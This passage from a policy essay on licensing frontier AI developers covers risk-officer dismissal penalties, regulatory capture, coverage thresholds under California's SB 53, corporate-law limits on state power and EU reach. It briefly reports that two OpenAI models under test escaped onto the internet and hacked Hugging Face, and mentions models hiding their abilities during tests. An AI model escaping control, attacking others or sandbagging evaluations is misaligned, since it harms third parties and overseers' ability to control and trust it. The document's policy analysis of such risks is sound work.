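3. After 90 days, the regulator installs a temporary risk officer or committee at the company's expense. Releases may resume once the temporary appointee has reviewed them, but the fine continues.
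4. After 180 days, the regulator may suspend the license. The company must stop training frontier models, but customers can keep using the existing ones.

The company could appeal each step to a court. Holding a license would not protect it from lawsuits. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and endorses Amodei's view that obeying AI legislation should not shield a company from liability. Otherwise, after a disaster that its risk officer had warned about, a developer might cite the regulator's approval of that officer as a defense.

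### Dismissing a risk officer

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue plans to release a model on April 10, and its chief risk officer objects. On March 1 the chief executive dismisses the officer without notice. The company has no deputy risk officer and leaves the post empty for six months.

The embedded evaluator reports the vacancy, and the regulator sends a notice on March 4. The daily fine of about $2.7 million begins on March 18. The ban on new releases takes effect on April 3 and stops the release planned for the following week. On June 2, the regulator installs a temporary officer, who must review the model before the company can release it. The regulator can suspend the license from August 31. By September 1, the fines have reached about $458 million.

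The fines are less than 5 percent of the company's revenue over those six months. The release ban probably hurts the company more, because it delays the model by at least 53 days and a rival may have released a better one by then. The chief executive could have avoided both losses by appointing a qualified successor in early March.

This example also shows a flaw in the sample license. If the release had been due on March 15, it would have gone ahead before the ban took effect, and the dismissal would have achieved what the chief executive intended. The license should therefore forbid any release while neither an officer nor a deputy is in place. That prohibition would apply even if the regulator had not yet noticed the vacancies.

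Existing law is much looser. In California, the same dismissal would break the law only if the developer had promised in its framework to keep a risk officer. The FRONTIER Act would add a fine of up to $1 million a day for breaking such a promise, or up to $184 million over the six months. But the developer could avoid the fine by first deleting the promise and publishing a justification, unless the Under Secretary had made a risk officer a minimum requirement.

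A regulator can easily establish that a post is empty. A shrewder chief executive would fill it the next day with a loyal friend. The regulator could reject a plainly unqualified candidate, but it might have no grounds to reject a competent one who avoids conflict. If the log then showed 2 objections a year where the previous officer had raised 30, the regulator would have a reason to investigate but no proof that the new officer was holding back, since the company's safety work might have improved.

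### Capture by the leading companies

Amodei (2026) acknowledged in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that critics accuse Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture when it calls for regulation. The suspicion is reasonable, since Altman was an early advocate of licensing and several contributors to the 2023 paper on it worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic have also both published detailed plans for their own regulation.

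A company's support for a rule doesn't make the rule bad. In the example of the two labs, both want a binding rule because it leaves them with 48 instead of 34. But each developer has a reason to favor checks that it already has. Anthropic has embedded evaluators, so a duty to admit them would be easier for it to meet than for a rival that has never let outsiders in. A legislature can reduce this advantage by requiring a function, such as an informed person who can delay a release, and letting companies propose how to provide it.

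Capture can also happen later, if officials adopt the industry's view of its problems or hope to work in the industry. In 2024 a House of Lords committee urged the British government to guard against capture by improving governance and transparency in its technology department and AI Safety Institute, according to Burges Salmon. A licensing agency could publish its meetings with companies and bar senior officials from joining a license holder for two years. The ban would make it harder to hire technical staff, who might earn several times as much at a lab. The FRONTIER Act takes the milder step of requiring the Government Accountability Office to report yearly on whether IVOs are independent of the industry.

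### The cost to newcomers

A licensing requirement can protect established companies even if they had no part in writing it. Suppose the four conditions cost every company $20 million a year. A developer that spends $10 billion on AI over three years, the minimum for the FRONTIER Act's top tier, would pay about 0.6 percent of its yearly AI spending. A start-up spending $100 million a year would pay 20 percent.

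Exempting smaller companies solves most of this problem, but a growing company will eventually lose the exemption. Waiting for a license may then hurt it more than the cost. An established developer can keep releasing models under its existing license, while a newcomer has to wait for its first. If the regulator takes nine months to issue a license and major models come out about every 110 days, the newcomer misses two rounds of releases.

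A licensing law could give the regulator 90 days to decide on an application and automatically grant a provisional license if the regulator missed the deadline. This would put pressure on the regulator instead of the applicant. It would also let an unfit company operate for a while, so the law should still require any company with a provisional license to have a risk officer and give an evaluator access.

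### Regulators who know less than the companies

A government agency will usually know less about a new model than the people who built it, which is a stronger objection to model permits than to governance conditions. An inspector needs deep technical knowledge to judge whether a model is hiding its abilities during a test. Finding out whether the risk officer saw the test result before the release does not require that knowledge, though judging whether the officer understood it is harder.

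The FRONTIER Act tries to get the missing expertise from private organizations. The Foundation for American Innovation traces this idea to a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark, in which the government sets the goals and licensed private regulators compete to meet them. The foundation argues that developers will avoid an IVO with a reputation for being slow or incompetent, and that the Commerce Department can revoke the license of one that does biased or shoddy work.

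Competition would probably make IVOs faster and cheaper, but not necessarily thorough, because developers may avoid a strict IVO as readily as an incompetent one. The threat of revoking an IVO's license works only if officials can recognize shoddy work. Under the bill, officials would also have to find every element of an IVO's plan adequate before licensing the IVO, including its methods for assessing developers. The government would therefore need much of the expertise it hoped to get from IVOs, although the bill allows it to consult panels of experts.

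*Guardrails for growth* describes Britain's AI Security Institute as an internationally recognized center for testing AI, but says it is not a regulator and depends on companies' cooperation for access to new models. A license condition could require companies to provide that access, and Britain would not have to build a new technical agency from scratch.

### Government leverage over license holders

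A government can also use its power to revoke licenses for purposes unrelated to safety. It might threaten to revoke a developer's license unless the developer changes how its models discuss politics or accepts a military contract.

In June 2026 the United States government showed that it could restrict the release of AI models without a licensing law. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework giving officials access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result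 a licensing system in practice.

Four months earlier, the same administration had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology because the company would not accept its terms. Even if the June decision was based entirely on safety, a developer in Anthropic's position could reasonably wonder whether its next dispute with the government would lead officials to block a release.

This history supports the argument that governments should not get another way to pressure developers. It also supports the opposite argument, that governments already have such power and a statute would at least limit it by requiring published reasons, deadlines and review by a judge. The second argument is more convincing if the statute replaces the informal power, but such a statute is hard to write.

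The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary of Commerce would have to justify each order at a hearing, and a developer could sue over a restriction that bypassed the procedure. But an official who gave a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival, might still be able to use export controls.

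The bill's temporary orders can last up to 45 days, and no court may review one until the Secretary has issued a final order, except on constitutional claims. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days. Under the bill, the Secretary could impose a restriction of that length and withdraw it before any judge had considered whether it was justified.

A company license would give the government more leverage than an order about one model, because the company would need the license to release any product. Congress could limit that leverage by listing the permitted conditions in the statute, so that a regulator could not add one about a model's political opinions or the company's customers. It could also allow an immediate appeal to a court that can restore the license while the case continues. Immediate review is risky when a model may be about to cause a disaster, but a dispute over a vacant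 position or missing meeting minutes can usually wait a week for a judge.

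## Which developers a rule must cover, and who has the power to impose it

A licensing law restrains only the companies that need a license. According to the competition argument, a rule should bind every frontier developer, because a covered lab loses business to any rival the rule misses. How many of them a law can bind depends partly on its coverage threshold, the measure that determines which developers it applies to. It also depends on whether the government that passes the law has authority over those developers' boards.

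### Computing power, spending or both

CSIS notes that American bills on frontier AI often set a high threshold for the computing power used in training. A common choice is 10²⁶ operations (additions and multiplications). Ball and Ramakrishnan explain that supporters of SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, saw this threshold as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4. No research had identified it as the point where models become dangerous.

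A compute threshold can miss capable models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before answering, along with a smaller version that beat many frontier models at coding but was almost certainly below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan also list work that a law would have to decide whether to count, including training runs that fail and restart, computing used to generate synthetic training data, and learning that continues after release.

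They prefer to base coverage on the company. Their sample statute covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one, though the figure is only an illustration. A company's spending changes more slowly than its training methods, and legislators can follow it more easily. But spending can be ambiguous too. A developer that buys $1.5 billion of chips and spreads the cost over five years reports an expense of $300 million a year, so the statute would have to specify whether it counts cash or accounting costs.

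SB 53 bases a developer's duties on its training compute and its revenue. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* defines a frontier developer under the law as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the later stages of training that adjust a model's behavior. The stricter duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million, according to a California Assembly analysis.

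The table applies the three thresholds to five invented developers.

| Developer | 10²⁶ operations | $1 billion a year on AI research | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leading lab:** largest model 3 × 10²⁶, research $10 billion, revenue $20 billion | Covered | Covered | All duties |
| **Newcomer:** largest model 6 × 10²⁵, research $2 billion, no revenue | Missed | Covered | Missed |
| **Trading firm using its model only in-house:** 1.5 × 10²⁶, research $600 million, revenue $3 billion | Covered | Missed | All duties |
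| **Foreign lab releasing open weights:** 5 × 10²⁵, research $700 million, revenue $300 million | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| **Group of three subsidiaries:** one model at 2 × 10²⁶, research $600 million each, joint revenue $2 billion | Covered | Missed, unless the law adds them together | All duties |

Each simple threshold, used alone, misses a domestic rival. A law that covered developers passing either one would include everyone in the table except the foreign lab. SB 53 is narrower because revenue matters only once a developer has passed the computing test. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention either-or thresholds as a possibility but warn that computing power gets cheaper, so a fixed number of operations eventually covers companies far behind the frontier. Legislators could reduce that problem by also setting a minimum training cost for coverage, as a late amendment to SB 1047 did at $100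 million.

### Newcomers, in-house users and subsidiaries

A new developer could realistically train a frontier model before it has much revenue. Safe Superintelligence, a lab founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by the following spring without selling a product. If such a company trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, SB 53 would require it to report serious incidents but would not require a safety framework until the year after its revenue passed $500 million. A lab whose sales began rising sharply in January 2027 would have until January 2028, long enough for about three major releases at the industry's usual pace. The sample statute removes that delay by counting planned spending.

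A proposed ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists several other company tests, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, and more than 500 employees working on AI. The fundraising test could identify a new company before it had trained a model or sold anything.

Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that uses a powerful model privately to make money in financial markets. A law that applies only when a company releases a model would not cover that developer. SB 53 applies once training begins and counts all of a company's revenue, including trading profits.

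A company might try to escape a rule by splitting itself into subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have tools against this. Banking regulators, for example, treat companies under common control as connected, and judges can sometimes hold an owner responsible for what its subsidiary does. There are also so few frontier developers that it would be easy to notice if one suddenly split into three. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue together, so dividing sales among subsidiaries does not help a company avoid the law.

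Splitting the training between companies is a more promising way to avoid coverage. One company might train a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, and another might add 4 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning. The total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ exceeds SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶, but the law covers a developer only if it used, or intended to use, more than 10²⁶ operations itself. A court would probably treat two sister companies acting together as one developer. It would have less reason to do so if the second company had downloaded an unrelated company's open model and improved it.

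### Anthropic's models below the threshold

In December 2026 the computing threshold turned out to miss many of the models it was meant to identify. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that the company trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, which California also counts, so Anthropic did not get below the threshold by leaving that stage out.

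This does not exempt Anthropic from SB 53, because a single model above the threshold is enough to cover the whole company. A commenter on the same post points out that the statement does not rule out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more compute. That is an outsider's guess, but Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for SB 53, which suggests that it considers itself covered. The definition includes any developer that "has trained" such a model, so a lab that switches to smaller models also remains covered.

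But a law can cover a company without covering all its models. The statutory text that Kodama and Chen reproduce requires a developer to apply its framework to its frontier models and to report incidents involving them. If Anthropic's best new model took 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which is below the threshold for a frontier model, the company would still be a large developer, but neither duty would clearly extend to that model. A statute can avoid this gap in its governance requirement by giving the chief risk officer authority over every model the company considers dangerous, including those below the threshold.

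A company's conduct can also fall outside the law for reasons unrelated to computing power. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to Mission Local, OpenAI did not have to report the hack to the state because SB 53 requires companies to report only certain incidents that happen outside an evaluation. OpenAI itself disclosed the hack and later asked for a tougher law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

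The computing threshold will miss more developers if training becomes more efficient. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would take 5 × 10²⁵ in 2028. SB 53 would still cover the established labs, which have checks to lose, because of their old models. But a newcomer that threatens them could match those models in 2028 without crossing the threshold.

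A better measure of models might help, but the leading candidate, pretraining loss, has a similar flaw. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested basing limits partly on it. Kaplan explains that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that made o1 so much better at reasoning.

California can revise its thresholds, but the process is slow. Before passing SB 53, the legislature removed the attorney general's power to adjust them. The California Department of Technology must instead recommend changes every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and only the legislature can adopt them. The department has to favor definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before they start training, and that outsiders can verify. Computing power is hard for outsiders to verify, since Anthropic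 says public estimates of its training runs have usually been too high. Spending is easier to check at a listed company because its accounts are audited.

The Governor of California describes the state's proposed baseline standards as ones that "all AI companies must follow." Taken literally, that would leave out no rival developers, but it would also cover a start-up with ten employees. A legislature could apply basic testing rules that broadly, but it would have little reason to make such a small company hire a chief risk officer.

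### The law that governs a company's board

Even a well-drawn threshold is useless if the state cannot regulate the developers it covers. Anthropic and OpenAI have headquarters in California but are Delaware corporations. Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state where a company is incorporated governs relations among its directors, officers and shareholders. Delaware law therefore determines how Anthropic's shareholders elect directors and what duties those directors owe them. California law still governs how Anthropic treats its employees and customers in the state.

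The internal affairs doctrine keeps states from imposing contradictory requirements on a company's governance. If California required shareholders to elect every director and New York reserved two seats for public officials, no board could satisfy both. The doctrine also lets a company choose its governance law by choosing where to incorporate. SpaceX moved from Delaware to Texas in 2024, and Texas law permits the company's 3 percent ownership threshold for shareholder lawsuits.

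California has tried to override the doctrine before. One of its statutes applies parts of its corporate law to some companies that are incorporated elsewhere but do most of their business in the state and have mostly Californian shareholders. In *VantagePoint v. Examen* (2005), an investor relied on that statute to demand a separate vote that would have let it block the merger of a Delaware company. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected the demand, holding that only Delaware law applied. A California court might be more willing to apply the statute, but a company can often arrange for disputes about its governance to go to Delaware's courts.

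The closest precedent for an AI governance requirement is two California laws on board diversity. A 2018 law required listed companies with their main offices in California to have at least one woman on the board, and later up to three. A 2020 law required them to have directors from underrepresented racial, ethnic or sexual minorities. Both laws also covered companies incorporated in other states, and set fines of $100,000 for a first violation and $300,000 for later ones.

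A Los Angeles court struck down both laws in 2022 for violating the California constitution's guarantee of equal protection, ruling on the 2020 law on underrepresented groups in April and the law on women in May. In 2023 a federal judge also ruled against the 2020 law because it classified people by race. Opponents had argued that the internal affairs doctrine barred California from choosing the directors of a Delaware company, but the judges could decide the cases without settling that point.

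These rulings therefore help neither side much in a dispute about AI. A rule requiring independent directors on a risk committee does not sort people by race or sex, so the reasoning that defeated the diversity laws would not apply. But California could not cite those laws as proof that it may regulate a Delaware company's board. If the state ordered Anthropic to add three independent directors, the company would have a serious argument that the order was invalid, and the result would be hard to predict.

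### Orders and conditions

A state has a better chance if it regulates what a company does there and makes a governance check a condition of doing it. Compare two possible California laws:

- **A direct order:** every frontier developer based in California must have a board risk committee with a majority of independent directors.
- **A condition on business:** no developer may sell access to a frontier model in California unless someone with no responsibility for research or sales has reviewed the safety tests and signed a report on them.

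The order changes who sits on the board, which the internal affairs doctrine protects, and a company could avoid it by moving its headquarters. The condition regulates sales to Californians and lets the company decide whether the reviewer is a director, an officer or an outsider. It applies equally to a Delaware company in San Francisco, a Texas company and a French one, so it comes much closer to binding every rival.

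New York uses this method in finance. Since 2017, its Department of Financial Services has required most of the companies it licenses to appoint a chief information security officer who reports to the board in writing at least once a year. The requirement comes with the license, so it applies wherever the company is incorporated. New York's AI law does not give the department a similar power to license AI developers.

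Courts have also accepted conditions with large effects in other states. In 1961 a California appeals court let the state refuse a permit to Western Air Lines, a Delaware company that wanted to take away voting rights from its shareholders. In 2023 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, though nearly all the farms were in other states. Neither case involved a frontier developer's board, and a judge might treat a condition that merely restated the direct order as the order itself. A condition should be more likely to survive a legal challenge the more closely it concerns the safety of what the company sells.

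A state may find it easier to protect an officer from dismissal than to choose the officer. In *Lidow v. Superior Court* (2012), a California appeals court let the former chief executive of a Delaware company sue under California law, where he alleged that the company had forced him out for complaining about possible illegal conduct. The court held that such retaliation went beyond the company's internal affairs. On that reasoning, California could probably protect a chief risk officer who objects to a dangerous release, although the law of the state of incorporation would govern an ordinary dismissal.

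### Washington's attempts to override the states

Congress can regulate boards directly, as it did with audit committees in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and it can override state laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's spending bill with a moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

The president then tried to block state AI laws without Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, he told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge the laws in court, and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so each law stays in force unless a court blocks it. The task force has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute.

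By late November 2026 Congress still had not overridden the state laws. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan outlined a revised FRONTIER Act on November 19 that would set a federal floor, a national minimum that states may exceed. A ceiling, by contrast, forbids states to go further. A floor would still let California require a risk officer with the power to delay a release, while a ceiling that required only published frameworks would not.

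A ceiling with a strong governance requirement would bind every American developer equally and spare them disputes about which state's law applies, but a ceiling without one would leave governance checks voluntary everywhere. Hashim and colleagues thought the revised bill or a new SAFE AI Act might pass, but called the prospects for legislation within a few months grim. They expected faster action from California, whose governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to start work on the state's recommendations in January.

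### Reaching developers abroad

Kodama and Chen explain that the safety requirements in the European Union's AI Act bind every frontier developer that has used at least 10²⁵ operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the AI Office grants a waiver. California's threshold is ten times higher, so a model trained with 4 × 10²⁵ operations would fall under the EU's rules but not California's definition of a frontier model. A developer based outside the EU must also appoint a representative within it. Releasing a model's weights for free does not exempt a developer that meets the EU threshold.

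The EU can enforce its rules against an American or Chinese company that sells in Europe, but it does not claim the power to choose that company's directors. Adopting the governance arrangements in the EU's code of practice is one way for a company to show that it meets a condition of selling there. This approach is also the most likely to work for a state.

The EU AI Act's reach also has a gap, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A foreign company that used its best model only internally might therefore have no obligations under the Act, even if that model were more dangerous than any on the market.

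A developer can also refuse to sell in Europe, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld a new version of its Llama model from the region because of regulatory uncertainty. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the developer earns there. In the earlier example, a lab earned 50 and gained 4 by dropping its check. If a fifth of its earnings came from Europe, leaving would cost it 10, so it would stay and keep the check. It would leave only if Europe supplied less than 8 percent of its earnings. A company that stays will probably keep the check worldwide, because a chief risk officer who could object only to European releases would be awkward.

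Open weights are harder to control because anyone can copy them once they are online. Losing access to a country's market is no threat to a developer that earns nothing there. A government could instead regulate the cloud companies that host the model for paying customers. SB 1047 would have placed some obligations on companies that supply computing power, but California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to developers.

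### How much one missed rival matters

A rival the rule doesn't cover matters most when it is close enough to take customers. If a check delays each release by 30 days, a lab six months ahead of an uncovered rival still releases its next model five months ahead, but a lab two weeks ahead releases after the rival. Rivals further behind can still win customers on price, but those customers may not care about having the newest model, and a covered lab could not win them back by dropping its check.

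A delay that recurs with every model is more dangerous than a single delay. Suppose the check also holds up the start of training on the next model, so that a 110-day cycle becomes 140 days. The lab then loses about 78 days a year to a rival that keeps its old pace, and a six-month lead disappears in a little over two years. If the lab can train the next model while the risk officer reviews the last one, it loses 30 days only once. A legislature that cannot regulate every rival should therefore prefer checks that run alongside development.

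American and European law has less influence over China than over any other rival. China's best models trail the leading American ones by some months, and its developers can earn enough revenue at home without accepting other countries' conditions. A check that repeatedly stopped American training could cause the United States to lose its lead, with military consequences that matter far more than lost customers. This is a strong objection to long pauses imposed by one country alone, but a weak one to a risk committee or a protected risk officer, which may delay developers by a few weeks. Security checks could help preserve the lead by making algorithms harder to steal. Ball and Ramakrishnan treat the size of the American lead, and which rules would protect or erode it, as open questions.
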